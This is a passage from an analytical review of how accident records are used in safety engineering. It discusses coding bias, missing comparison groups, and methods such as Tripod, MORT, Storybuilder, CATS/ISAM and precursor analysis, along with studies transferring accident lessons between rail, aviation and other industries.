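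Even if coders agreed perfectly, any errors an investigator had put into the report would remain. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals. Each manual assumed some model of how accidents happen, and in general they directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The paper argues that the causes in a report reflect such assumptions. So if a railway and a hospital adopt similar manuals, their reports will tend to contain similar causes.

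This evidence comes from manuals rather than from observing investigators at work. A direct test would be to have investigators with different manuals analyse the same accident. The *Sewol* comparison, which comes fairly close to this, had analysts apply two methods to one accident, and their lists had very little in common.

A cause can also go unrecorded because its category is unfamiliar. O'Connor recalls a study of 263 US Navy diving accidents in which nobody had used the category "crew resource management", an aviation term for teamwork and communication in the cockpit. Divers don't generally know the term, so its absence is weak evidence that they communicated well.

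Readers often can't check how an analyst's expectations affected the result. In Waterson's review of 26 AcciMap studies, 15 did not describe how the analysts had built the diagram. Recommendations are not a reliable guide to an investigation's findings either. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) notes that earlier research had found that cognitive and political biases influence which remedies investigators propose.

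### Hindsight, blame and unreported events

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The engineer on the invented freighter had silenced the same alarm about twenty times that month. An investigator who knows that the ship ran aground will probably call the last silencing an error, although nobody recorded the earlier ones as errors. This hindsight bias may be one reason Wright found more contributory factors in serious railway accidents than in near misses. Hiding the outcome from those who judge the causes, as the construction researchers did in their blind test, would reduce the problem.

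Blame affects both what witnesses say and where an investigation stops. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, notes that people may fear prosecution or discipline after an accident, and that those involved often want an easy explanation. In a guide for investigators, Dekker contrasts treating human error as the conclusion of an investigation with treating it as a starting point for asking how tools, tasks and the organisation made the error likely. He includes "managerial deficiencies" among the labels that can end an inquiry too early. A scheme that moves the blame from operators to managers therefore doesn't necessarily explain more.

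Many events never reach a database. Suppose a company has 100 equipment failures and 100 lapses by staff, and staff report 80 of the failures but only 10 of the lapses. Equipment failures will appear eight times as common in its database. Reporting habits also differ between industries, so this bias may not cancel out when industries are compared. O'Connor warns that a scheme developed for aviation may not suit fishing or construction, where operators understand and report human error less.

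### The missing comparison group

Even a complete and accurate accident record leaves out operations in which nothing went wrong. Suppose crews were poorly trained in 80 percent of shipping accidents, but also on 70 percent of uneventful voyages. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly poor training indicates an accident, is 0.80 / 0.70, or about 1.14. If one voyage in 10,000 ends in an accident, learning that a crew is poorly trained raises the estimated risk only to about 1.14 in 10,000.

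An accident database provides the 80 percent but not the 70 percent, and the conclusion depends on both:

| Uneventful voyages with poor training | Likelihood ratio | Accidents per 10,000 voyages with poor training | Accidents per 10,000 voyages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.0 |

The accident record would look the same in all four cases. In the last one, poor training is less common in accidents than in ordinary work.

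A factor with a likelihood ratio near 1 can still matter for prevention. In the 70 percent row, poorly trained crews have about 1.7 times the accident rate of other crews. If poor training causes the whole difference, training every crew well would prevent a third of all accidents, because so many crews are poorly trained. In the 80 percent row, the same training would prevent none. A shipping company can't tell from accident reports which row it is in.

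Investigators could object that they record a factor only if they can trace how it contributed to the accident. This is a good answer for specific physical causes, since nobody needs a comparison group to establish that seawater came in through a corroded pipe. It is weaker for factors such as poor training or schedule pressure, which are many steps removed from the accident, so an investigator has to judge what would have happened without them. Rasmussen thought that routine work creates the conditions for accidents and that normal variation in someone's behaviour then triggers them. If he was right, many contributory factors will also be common in uneventful operations.

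Researchers can use a comparison group when they can measure a factor the same way in accidents and in uneventful operations. For example, road-safety researchers have compared alcohol levels in drivers who crashed with those in other drivers at similar places and times. Studies that apply a scheme such as HFACS to both accidents and uneventful operations seem to be rare.

Some hospital researchers have begun to apply HFACS to everyday work. Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues (2018), in *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, had three analysts use it to classify 1,137 disruptions to the work of a trauma centre. Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, similarly classified observations of heart surgery and reported kappas of about 0.64 in two studies. Analysts can evidently apply HFACS to everyday work with moderate consistency. But a list of disruptions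 omits the operations that went smoothly, and neither paper provides matching figures for accidents, so they can't show which factors make harm more likely.

### Catalogues as a source of questions

Defenders of accident catalogues can reply that the frequencies don't matter much. An engineer who reads that an operator ignored an alarm after repeated false ones can ask whether a new system will produce false alarms too. The question is worth asking if the problem appeared in 5 percent of past accidents or 50 percent.

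Disagreement between analysts can even help, because pooling their findings can catch causes that most of them miss. In O'Connor's fixed-wing case, the experts thought that a lack of technical knowledge had contributed, but only about 16 percent of the aviators chose that code. If ten such aviators worked independently and pooled their findings, their list would have about an 81 percent chance of including it. The list would also contain more mistakes, but considering an unnecessary question usually takes an engineer little effort.

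Analysts would not necessarily agree more if they ignored past accidents and reasoned from a description of the system instead. Hulme tested one such method of predicting risks in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS* and found only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

The reply is convincing, but accepting it limits what the catalogue can be used for. If the frequencies are unreliable, engineers can't use them to rank hazards or estimate probabilities. They also can't treat a gap in the catalogue as evidence that a hazard is absent, because investigators may never have looked for it. And the catalogue no longer supports the claim that most accidents share causes, because that claim is about frequency.

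The catalogue's value then depends on whether it helps engineers find real hazards that equally skilled engineers would miss without it. Entries such as "inadequate supervision" would probably add little, because most engineers could think of them without reading accident reports.

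## Methods that build a safety analysis from accident databases

Unreliable frequencies harm some uses of accident records much more than others. A factory manager who checks a site against a list of common weaknesses only needs the list to be relevant. A regulator who wants to know how many accidents a new landing procedure would cause needs a probability for every step that could lead to one. Both are doing accident-data-driven safety analysis, which derives hazards, causes or probabilities from records of past events, whereas prospective hazard analysis starts from a description of the system.

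### Fixed lists of weaknesses

Tripod came out of research that Shell funded at the universities of Leiden and Manchester in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers held that managers can control human error best by controlling the conditions in which people work. They listed eleven general failure types: hardware, design, maintenance management, procedures, error-enforcing conditions, housekeeping, incompatible goals, communication, organisation, training and defences.

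Analysts use one version, Tripod Beta, to investigate accidents. The analyst describes the accident as a chain of steps in which something harmful acts on a person or object, then looks for the barriers that should have interrupted the chain. On the invented freighter, seawater flooded the engine room, and the response to the high-water alarm was a barrier that failed. The immediate cause was that the engineer silenced the alarm, the precondition was a month of false alarms, and the underlying cause was a postponed repair, which falls under maintenance management. The analyst makes recommendations only about barriers and underlying causes, so the company would replace the switch and change how it schedules repairs rather than only retrain the engineer.

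The other version, Tripod Delta, doesn't need an accident. Staff answer a questionnaire about everyday symptoms of trouble, and the analyst turns the answers into a profile of how well the organisation controls each failure type. Managers then work on the few it controls worst. Because sites without accidents can fill in the questionnaire, Tripod Delta could provide the comparison group that accident databases lack. Researchers could test the profiles by checking whether sites with poor ones later have more accidents than other sites doing the same work. The list of failure types is less universal than its designers intended, since a version for hospitals covers only five domains, with 15 questions on each.

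Tripod works less well on records collected for other purposes. In an exploratory study of Dutch road accidents from 1993, SWOV, the national road-safety research institute, found that applying Tripod directly to police records caused many reliability problems. A police form may record which driver failed to give way, but it rarely contains enough information to choose between Tripod categories such as "training" and "incompatible goals". SWOV advised analysts to collect extra data and work in teams.

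The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) is a much longer list, with roughly 1,500 basic items arranged as a diagram. William Johnson developed it for the US Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1970s. The analyst starts from the loss at the top and first separates risks that managers knowingly accepted from things they overlooked. The overlooked items are divided into failures of specific controls, such as a missing guard, and weaknesses in the management system. The analyst works down the branches and marks each item as adequate, less than adequate or unknown.

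Separating accepted risks from oversights is useful but can be difficult. NASA's managers had accepted limited damage to the space shuttle's seals, so an analyst could call the Challenger accident an accepted risk. The analyst could also call it an oversight, because the managers had misjudged what they were accepting. "Less than adequate" is just as open to judgement, particularly once the analyst knows an accident followed.

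Neither list provides frequencies, so both are useful mainly as reminders of what to ask.

### Accident paths through barriers

Storybuilder, the database that Bellamy used to compare fatal and non-fatal accidents, preserves more of the sequence. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, runs it. According to RIVM's *StoryBuilder User Manual* (2012), the database then contained about 23,000 accidents that the labour inspectorate had investigated, and it used 36 diagrams, one for each occupational hazard. Each diagram is a bow-tie, with causes and preventive barriers on the left, the loss of control in the middle, and consequences on the right.

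An analyst reads the inspector's report and enters the accident as a path through one of these diagrams. If a painter breaks a hip falling from a ladder that slid on a wet floor, the path might pass through "ladder not stable", then through the reason this barrier failed, such as the painter not using a stabiliser the employer had provided, and end at the broken hip. After entering thousands of accidents, analysts can count how many paths pass through each box. For major chemical accidents, RIVM also records the type of company, the type of incident and the characteristics of the victims. *Presenting RIVM's publically available database of Dutch Major Hazard Chemical Accidents* (Kooi, Bellamy and Jan Manuel, 2019) lists better detection of the precursors to major accidents as one of the database's purposes.

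These counts show which barriers failed in the recorded accidents, but not how often each barrier fails, because painters whose stabilisers worked are not in the database. RIVM addressed part of this problem in a separate risk model by estimating how much time workers spend on hazardous activities and how good the safety measures at their workplaces are. With those estimates, analysts can calculate the risk for an activity, a job, a company or an industry. The result applies to a particular company only if its ladders and working methods resemble those on which the average is based.

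RIVM (2021) describes a new questionnaire for inspectors based on Storybuilder's boxes. It should make reports more complete and easier to compare, but an inspector who follows it is less likely to notice a cause that has no box. RIVM recommends keeping the questionnaire up to date because ways of working change. Updates would also reduce the problem of missed causes if someone regularly reads accounts that do not fit the boxes.

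### From a count to a frequency

Numerical methods turn such counts into frequencies. Suppose an industry has had 12 accidents in 4 million operations, or 3 per million. Every accident began with the same triggering event, and the last barrier against it fails 1 time in 20. The triggering event must then occur about

3 / 0.05 = 60 times per million operations.

That makes 240 triggering events in 4 million operations, or 60 per million. The barrier stopped 228 of them. If engineers halve the barrier's failure rate to 1 in 40, the accident rate becomes 60 × 0.025 = 1.5 per million operations.

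The accident database supplied only the 12 failures. The barrier's failure rate of 1 in 20 has to come from tests, simulators or reports of events that the barrier stopped. If staff report only half of the 228 events it stopped, an analyst will count 114 successes and 12 failures and estimate that the barrier fails almost 1 time in 10. The analyst will also estimate that the triggering event happens about 32 times per million, roughly half its real frequency.

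Chance adds further uncertainty. For an industry with 12 accidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6 to 5.2 per million. The estimate for the triggering event has the same relative uncertainty, even if the 1 in 20 figure is exact.

Halving the accident rate also requires everything else to stay the same. If operators trust the better barrier and become less careful, so that triggering events rise from 60 to 90 per million, the accident rate will be 2.25 per million, a reduction of a quarter instead of half. If triggering events double, the rate will not fall at all. The engineers cannot tell from the original 12 accident reports which of these will happen.

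Halving the number of triggering events would have reduced accidents by as much as halving the barrier's failure rate. To decide which to reduce, analysts also need to know what each reduction would cost and how large it could be.

### CATS and the cockpit in the dark

The Dutch Causal Model for Air Transport Safety, or CATS, makes this kind of calculation for all commercial aviation. Dutch politicians had worried about air accidents since 1992, when a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an apartment building in Amsterdam, and in 2001 parliament required the government to develop a causal model. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) explains how a group of universities, laboratories and consultants built it.

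CATS has 33 event sequence diagrams, each of which starts with an initiating event and branches according to whether later events happen. Each event has a fault tree, which breaks it down into combinations of causes. The model multiplies the probabilities of two independent causes if an event needs both, and combines them into a probability higher than either alone if one is enough. The builders then joined all the diagrams in a Bayesian belief net, a network of variables whose probabilities depend on each other, so that a shared influence such as fatigue could affect several parts of a flight at once.

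One diagram concerns spatial disorientation, in which pilots lose track of how their aircraft is positioned and moving. The initiating event has a probability of 8.36 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, and the crew then fails to keep control with a probability of 0.383:

8.36 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.383 ≈ 3.20 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per flight, or about one in 31 million.

Analysts read accident reports to find out why pilots become disoriented, and recorded how each safety barrier had failed. One report described the Gulf Air Airbus that crashed off Bahrain on a moonless night in August 2000. The captain had switched off the autopilot once he could see the airfield. He approached too fast, turned a full circle to lose speed, and abandoned the landing. During the climb he wrongly felt that the nose was rising too far and pushed it 15 degrees down, 1,000 feet above the sea. The first officer did not challenge him, and when the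 ground-proximity warning sounded, the captain responded only by raising the flaps.

The analysts translated this account into fault-tree events: darkness, autopilot not capable, attitude indicator not used, lack of monitoring, and incorrect recovery. At least one of these codes, "autopilot not capable", is debatable, because the captain had chosen to switch the autopilot off and the tree also contains "flight crew preference for manual flight". Choosing that code instead would give less weight to the limits of autopilots and more to airline policy. The analysts had only ten accidents of this type, so recoding one moves a tenth of the total from one cause to another.

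The diagram's builders found no non-fatal incidents of disorientation to study. Yet the diagram's probabilities imply about 16 recoveries for every ten crashes, so the causes in the fault tree come only from crashes, which are the minority of cases. For other accident types with few or no accidents, the builders used incidents in which a barrier had worked. Both choices assume that the causes are the same whether or not the crew recovers.

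Missing data was a problem throughout. The international database that the Ministry supplied had about 35,000 occurrences, but only a few percent of its reports on aircraft flown into the ground mentioned the state of the ground-proximity warning system, so analysts had to go back to the original investigation reports. They also used observations of pilots on flights with and without accidents, which gave parts of the model a comparison group.

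### Adjusting CATS, and checking it

The basic probabilities in CATS describe an average commercial flight. To assess a particular kind of flight, an analyst multiplies the probability of each affected event by a modification factor:

modification factor = probability in the specific case / average probability

A factor of 2 for "lack of monitoring", for example, means that the crew fails to monitor twice as often as average. Some factors come from data, such as the higher fatal accident rates of cargo flights, while others, including those for wet runways and bird control, come from judgement. The fault trees treat these influences as independent even though many occur together, and according to the Ministry's report, combining them may exaggerate their effect.

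Errors as small as a factor of 1.5 can also quickly build up to orders of magnitude, according to the report. Six such errors in the same direction would make the result more than 11 times too high or too low. One event in the disorientation tree came from a single accident, and its 90 percent uncertainty range spanned nearly a factor of 100.

The report distinguishes between two uses of CATS. The first is to ask how a group of existing flights, such as night flights by older aircraft, differs from the average. The relationships in the model should still hold, because the data included such flights. The second is to change a relationship in the model, for example by supposing that an airline fits a type of engine to aircraft that have never had it. The report says that this requires even more care, since nobody can guarantee that the old data and expert opinions remain valid. Introducing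 an autonomous aircraft would be a very large change of this kind.

The builders used all the available data to construct CATS, so they could not test it on independent accidents. They checked the arithmetic and showed example results to experts, but left detailed case studies and comparisons with other models for later. Because they worked down from the total probabilities of past accidents, the model's totals would match those accidents even if the builders had divided the probabilities incorrectly among causes.

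Later accidents could provide a real test of the model. It predicts about one disorientation crash a year at 30 million flights a year, so testing even that total would take several years of accident data, and testing the causes below it would take many more.

### The American model and new procedures

The US Federal Aviation Administration adapted CATS into its Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM), which has 35 event sequences and 4,552 nodes. Dillon-Merrill, Bier and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Risk in Commercial Aviation with Fault Trees and Event Sequence Diagrams*, explain that a working group kept 30 European sequences and added five, including landing on a taxiway. Because the European model relied on past accidents, the group also added possible events that might not have happened yet. Specialists then traced past accidents through the diagrams to look for missing causes,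 and mostly asked for more detail.

In ISAM, the same group of causes for "incorrect flight crew actions" appears 167 times: poor information, poor teamwork, poor procedures, equipment failure, and environmental or other factors. Repeating the group is a practical way to build a large model, but these causes recur because the builders repeated them.

Zare Noghabi and Shortle (2017) state that historical incidents and accidents provide the point estimates for the model's probabilities. These records do not determine every probability. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Event Sequence Diagrams for Aircraft Accident Scenarios*, Noh and Shortle (2015) explain that analysts knew how often the initiating events and final outcomes occurred, and solved equations to infer the probabilities in between. When there were more unknowns than equations, the analysts added assumptions, such as spreading the probability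 evenly among events. Some outcomes had a frequency of zero because no such accident was on record, although the true probability was surely higher.

This affects which barriers appear important. Noh and Shortle compared several measures, three of which can be applied to the barrier that fails 1 time in 20:

| Measure | What it compares | Result for the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | The share of accidents that would disappear if the barrier never failed | 100% |
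| Risk achievement worth | The accident rate if the barrier always failed, divided by the present rate | 60 / 3 = 20 |
| Birnbaum | The accident rate if the barrier always failed, minus the rate if it never failed | 60 per million |

A barrier that has never failed has a recorded failure probability of zero, so its Fussell-Vesely score is also zero, however many accidents it prevents. In the take-off sequence that Noh and Shortle examined, 8 of the 11 later events had a probability of zero. The researchers therefore ranked events by the other two measures, and by a method that tries every combination of extreme probabilities without using the historical values.

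Noh and Shortle also looked for events that mattered across the whole model. Its 205 branching events have only 27 different labels, and "flight crew does not maintain control" appears 75 times. They treated events with the same label as the same event, but pointed out that an event's real probability depends on what came before it. For instance, a runway is more likely to be too short if the crew rejects the take-off at high speed.

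The FAA wanted ISAM mainly to assess NextGen, its programme to modernise air traffic control. Analysts first link about 500 known hazards to events in the model, and experts judge which groups of hazards NextGen would affect. The model then takes estimates of how each NextGen improvement changes the probabilities of events, and compares the resulting risk with the baseline (Shortle, 2015, *Sensitivity Analysis for the Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM)*).

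Dillon-Merrill and colleagues give the example of switching the landing direction more often when the wind shifts. This should reduce overruns caused by tailwinds, but it could confuse controllers and crews and put more aircraft on the wrong runway. Suppose 10 million landings now lead to four tailwind overruns and one runway collision. If experts estimate that the new procedure would halve the overruns and raise collisions by half, they would expect the total to fall from 5 to 3.5. If collisions tripled instead, the total would stay at 5, and the accidents would probably be deadlier. Past accidents provide the current rates, but the decision depends on how the procedure would affect collisions, which has to be estimated through expert judgement, simulation or a trial.

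### Precursors to a reactor accident

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and the core was not damaged. In March 1979 much the same sequence destroyed part of the core at Three Mile Island, where the reactor came from the same manufacturer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that year to identify events like the one at Davis-Besse before they recur with worse results.

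The programme mainly uses the event reports that plants must file. Analysts put each event into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other generator normally fails 1 time in 25, and if both fail, in 1 case in 20 the crew would not restore power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, so the event is a significant precursor even though nothing was damaged.

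If contaminated fuel stopped the first generator, the second may have the same fuel. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. With an even chance that the second generator fails too, the probability rises to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 1 in 40. An analyst could not choose between the two results from an event report that contains only the words "generator failed to start".

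Precursor analysis makes better use of minor events than Heinrich's triangle, because the analyst has to explain how each event could have become a serious accident. But the calculation includes only the paths in the plant model, so it will underestimate the probability of a serious accident if a harmless event reveals an interaction that nobody has modelled.

The programme's first report, in 1982, used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of about 2 to 5 core-damage accidents per thousand reactor-years. At that rate, American plants would have had about 8 to 20 such accidents in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years they operated over the next four decades, but they had none. The regulator and the industry changed plants and training a great deal after Three Mile Island, which probably explains part of the difference, but the estimate may also have been too high. The lack of accidents cannot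 show how much each explanation contributed.

### Reading whole reports

In *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports*, Holloway and Johnson recommend a much simpler use of accident records, in which engineers regularly read complete reports by professional investigators instead of relying on summaries. They had surveyed safety professionals in 1999 and found that remarkably few did this.

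They expect readers to become better at recognising myths about accidents, take unlikely events more seriously, understand the limits of mathematical models, and find useful research topics. They say they have not tested any of these benefits, and offer them as hypotheses based on their own experience.

Their best example of a myth is the belief that investigators usually blame individuals. They analysed 114 major reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board from 1996 to 2004, covering aviation, rail, roads, shipping, pipelines and hazardous materials. Organisations accounted for 50 percent of the causes and individuals for 31 percent. At least one organisational cause appeared in 80 percent of the reports, and at least one individual cause in 62 percent. This is good evidence about how one well-funded board investigated major accidents, but not about the thousands of minor ones.

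A full report can also correct the lesson people take from an accident. In 2001 a school bus in Omaha ran off a bridge, killing four people, and the board's members could not agree on the probable cause. A summary might mention only the driver, but the report describes a lane shift at roadworks, narrow lanes, an oncoming bus, no barrier between the lanes and an unrepaired railing. An engineer designing another road could check for most of these conditions but could do little with "driver error".

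Holloway and Johnson's argument about unlikely events is less convincing. They list several disasters, including both shuttle losses, in which people knew how bad a failure would be but underestimated its likelihood. They suggest that engineers who read such reports will more often choose to eliminate a severe hazard than to make it less likely. Eliminating the hazard is often sensible, but accident reports will always contain many underestimates, because events that people correctly judge to be very unlikely rarely happen and so rarely produce reports.

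Holloway and Johnson themselves warn against preparing for past accidents rather than future ones. Soon after his moon landing, Neil Armstrong, then a NASA official, rejected a proposal to research flight controls based on analogue computers and told the engineers that digital computers were the future. Accident reports from that time could not have shown how digital controls would fail. Holloway and Johnson also warn that, after a famous accident, researchers tend to find that their own technique would have prevented it.

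A direct test of their proposal would be to give two groups of engineers the same new design, have only one group read relevant reports first, and count the real hazards each group finds. Some researchers now use software to search the text of reports, because nobody can closely read tens of thousands of them. The same test would apply to that method.

### What each method can assess

Each "yes" in the table depends on the assumption beside it.

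| Method | Which hazards exist? | How often? | Which barrier matters? | What would a change do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod and MORT | Yes, for broad weaknesses, if the list fits the industry | No | Partly, if the analyst judges adequacy without hindsight | No |
| Storybuilder | Yes, for recorded types of accident, if the work has not changed | Yes, if exposure figures describe the same work as the accident reports | Yes, if inspectors look equally hard for every barrier failure | Only with a separate risk model, if other conditions stay the same |
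| CATS and ISAM | Yes, for past sequences and any that experts add, if the experts think of the important ones | Yes, if future flights resemble those in the data | Yes, if the model includes the links between barriers | Yes, if the estimated adjustments are right and nothing else changes |
| Precursor analysis | Yes, for reported events, if operators recognise and report them | Yes, if the plant model includes the paths that lead to core damage | Yes, if analysts recognise common-cause failures | Yes, if engineers can describe the change in the plant model |
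| Reading whole reports | Yes, for specific mechanisms, if the new system shares them | No | Partly, if the investigators examined the barriers that worked as well as those that failed | No, though a report may suggest what to test |

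## Tests of carrying accident knowledge from one domain to another

These methods mostly assess an industry from its own accidents. Designers of something new have to use another industry's records, and few researchers have tested whether this works. Irshad and Walsh's NASA study of aviation and rail reports is the most direct test. Other recent studies address narrower questions, such as whether companies predict injuries better when they pool their records, or whether software trained on one industry's reports can interpret another's.

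### From 6,805 records to 23 human errors

Irshad and Walsh used a NASA toolkit called the Manager for Intelligent Knowledge Access (MIKA). According to NASA's summary of *MIKA*, organisations often make little use of their safety reports, and only trained experts analyse them, working by hand. The toolkit is meant to find the useful parts of the reports faster.

It relies on two techniques, topic modelling and semantic search. Both start by using a language model to turn each passage of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. For example, "The engineer silenced the alarm" and "the driver cancelled the warning" share almost no words, but their vectors should be close together.

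Topic modelling sorts documents into groups with similar vectors, without anyone naming the groups in advance. The software lists words and phrases typical of each group, and a person decides what the group is about. One aviation group had phrases such as "spatial disorientation" and "instrument meteorological conditions", so the researchers interpreted it as being about pilots who became disoriented while flying on instruments in bad weather.

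Semantic search software returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the vector of the user's question. This avoids some mistakes of keyword search, which might return reports about building security for a question about cybersecurity.

The study had six steps:

1. The researchers collected the written descriptions of causes from 3,826 aviation records and 2,979 rail records.
2. The software found 260 topics in the aviation records and 208 in the rail records, each covering at least three records.
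3. The researchers kept 83 aviation topics and 42 rail topics that clearly concerned human error.
4. They merged similar topics into 25 aviation themes and 20 rail themes.
5. They wrote one to three search questions about each theme and read the top five results, turning to the full report when the database entry was too short.
6. From this reading they listed 14 human errors in aviation and 9 in rail, with the conditions that seemed to produce each one.

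For example, one rail topic included the phrases "acoustic warnings" and "failure respect light". The researchers interpreted it as drivers ignoring warnings, and searched for "What leads to drivers not respecting warnings?" The results included one driver who was not fully alert and another with little experience. Reduced alertness and inexperience became two of the conditions behind the error "not complying with signals".

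The method saves a lot of reading. With 45 themes, up to three questions per theme and five results per question, the researchers had at most 675 results to look at instead of 6,805 records. But a cause found in only one or two records can't form a topic, and rare causes may be the ones that designers are least likely to think of on their own.

### Three errors in common

Irshad and Walsh then compared the two lists, looking for similar themes rather than exact matches. They found three errors in both: failure to comply with an operating procedure, failure to maintain speed, and misrepresenting a signal. Only the last was linked to the same condition in both industries. That condition was inattention, one of ten recorded for the error. Of the other nine, seven came from the rail reports, including habitual driving and poor signal design, and two came from the aviation reports, high workload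 and a mistaken mental picture of the situation.

The researchers also judged whether each error found in only one industry could apply to the other:

| | Rail errors | Aviation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Found in both industries | 3 | 3 |
| Found in one, judged applicable to the other | 4 | 3 |
| Found in one, not judged applicable to the other | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 14 |

The four rail errors were poor route planning, poor signalling, not complying with signals and failing to perceive them. The three aviation errors were failure to communicate, loss of control, and failure to keep clear of obstacles in low flight. Applying them often required some reinterpretation. For example, "poor signalling" became air traffic controllers giving poor information, and "habitual driving", a condition behind one of the shared errors, became habitual piloting.

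Irshad and Walsh conclude that most of the errors can inform safety in the other domain, provided they are not specific to one domain. When domain-specific errors are included, the table shows seven of nine rail errors applying to aviation but only six of 14 aviation errors applying to rail. For example, exceeding the angle of attack, which makes a wing lose lift, has no equivalent on a train. Rail might therefore be a better source of lessons for aviation than aviation is for rail, though the aviation reports also gave less detail about why people made errors.

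### How much the overlap shows

Whether three shared errors are more than chance would produce depends on how many kinds of human error transport investigators could report. If there were 40 kinds, two random lists of 9 and 14 would share 9 × 14 / 40 ≈ 3 errors on average. Nobody knows the right number, and it depends on how specifically the errors are described. Irshad and Walsh say they kept the errors general so that they could compare them. With more specific descriptions they would probably have found fewer matches, since "failure to comply with an operating procedure" is general enough to fit almost any regulated industry.

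In his interview with ASME, Irshad says that finding any shared errors matters more than how many there are. But finding a match is weak evidence of real similarity, because two lists of errors described this broadly will nearly always have something in common.

The judgements of applicability are harder to interpret, because the researchers who made them were trying to show that lessons carry over. They report no independent judges and no measure of agreement. A simple check would be to mix the aviation errors with errors from, say, surgery and have rail engineers rate how applicable each one is. If they rated the surgical errors just as applicable, "applicable" would mean little more than that a person could make a similar mistake.

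The researchers also inferred some of the aviation conditions. They recorded high stress when a report described a pilot dealing with a sudden emergency, and high workload when an accident happened during take-off or landing. Both inferences are plausible, but they come from general knowledge about people. So when such a condition seems to apply to train drivers too, little of that finding comes from the accident reports.

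However, the four rail errors that the researchers judged applicable to aviation did not appear among the 14 errors they found in 3,826 aviation records. The errors may be present but poorly described, as Irshad and Walsh would expect because the aviation reports lack detail. Or they may be rare in aviation accidents, in which case an aircraft designer who relied on the rail list would spend effort on minor problems. Searching the full aviation reports for those four errors could show which explanation is right.

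The study also tested only the most favourable kind of cause. Of the 468 topics, the researchers removed 343 that concerned mechanical faults or outside events (such as pedestrians on level crossings) or were too unclear to use. This was reasonable for a study based on shared human psychology, but mechanical causes might also recur across domains. One discarded rail topic was about overheated roller bearings, for example, and aircraft also have bearings. For a machine without an operator, the discarded topics might be more useful than the ones the researchers kept.

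The 2024 study did not use the errors it identified to assess a new design. Irshad told ASME that the team has since used the findings in a hazard assessment of a remotely operated drone for hurricane relief, which he considers evidence that the method works in practice. He doesn't compare this with an assessment done without the findings, so it isn't clear which hazards the analysts would have missed. NASA researchers are building a tool, the Hazard Analysis DESigner (HADES), that would let analysts ask questions about the accident records through a chat assistant. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues propose using historical records in this way throughout the design of new kinds of aviation.

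### Pooled records from nine companies

*Safer Together* (Tixier and Hallowell, 2023) is a larger study that gives more reliable numbers on an easier problem. It used 57,262 accidents recorded by nine companies in three "domains" (construction, electric power lines, and oil and gas) to test whether a model trained on all the companies' accidents could predict injuries at one company better than a model trained only on that company's accidents.

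Software first reduced each report to a set of basic features of the work. If a worker carrying a plank to a truck tripped on a cable, the features would be a cable, an object on the floor, lumber and a light vehicle. The models used such features to predict five outcomes, including the injury's severity and the body part affected.

Tixier and Hallowell scored the predictions with F1, which combines two measures. Suppose a company has 60 hand injuries, and a model labels 40 accidents as hand injuries and is right about 30. Its precision is 30 / 40 = 0.75, and its recall, the share of real hand injuries it found, is 30 / 60 = 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean:

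F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60, or 60 on a scale of 100.

A model can't get a high F1 by labelling everything a hand injury, because its precision would be poor. At the same precision, raising F1 from 60 to 64.4 would mean finding about 34 of the 60 hand injuries instead of 30.

The pooled models beat the company models in 41 of 50 cases, or 82 percent, with an average gain of 4.4 points. That average covers only the 41 wins. Counting the other nine cases as zero would reduce it to about 3.6 points, and the actual average must be lower because some of those cases were losses. The pooled models also had more chances to win because the researchers tried several versions of them. When the researchers averaged the results over companies, only 48 of the 150 scores for the pooled versions were higher than the best company models' scores.

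In the pooled models' favour, they usually had a harder task because they distinguished more kinds of injury. They could also help a company that has had too few accidents to train its own model.

Training a model on several companies' pooled records is an easier test than transferring it between industries. The companies worked mostly in North America, often did similar physical work, and some operated in more than one of the three domains. Ladders, cables and forklifts injure people in much the same way at an oil site and a building site. The researchers also included other records from the test company in the pooled training data, so they never tested a model on an unfamiliar organisation.

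Less prominently, the study also compares pooled models trained on all three domains with pooled models trained only on companies in the same domain, which is closer to a test of transfer. The single-domain models had the higher best score in 9 of 15 comparisons, so adding accidents from other industries made no consistent difference, even though the industries were similar. The models predicted what kind of injury an accident would cause, not why it happened, so even a clear success would be little evidence of shared causes.

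### A model trained on building sites

In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, a French team (Yapi, Latouche and colleagues, 2026) tested software on industries that were not in its training data. They split accident reports into short statements and gave each statement one of four roles. In an invented example, "a roofer was replacing tiles" describes the work situation, "the roof had no guard rail" an unfavourable condition, "he slipped and fell" the accident event, and "he broke his arm" the consequence.

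Researchers trained models on 42,244 statements from 6,040 construction accidents, then tested them, without further training, on reports from metalworking, from chemicals and plastics, and from an industrial cleaning company. Two experts had independently labelled every statement and agreed on 89 to 94 percent of them, with kappas of 0.83 to 0.91. This agreement is higher than in most tests of HFACS, as one would expect, because the experts chose among four roles and HFACS has 19 categories.

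The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the percentage of correct labels over the four roles. Guessing at random would score 25 percent.

| Tested on | Word-frequency model | Adapted language model |
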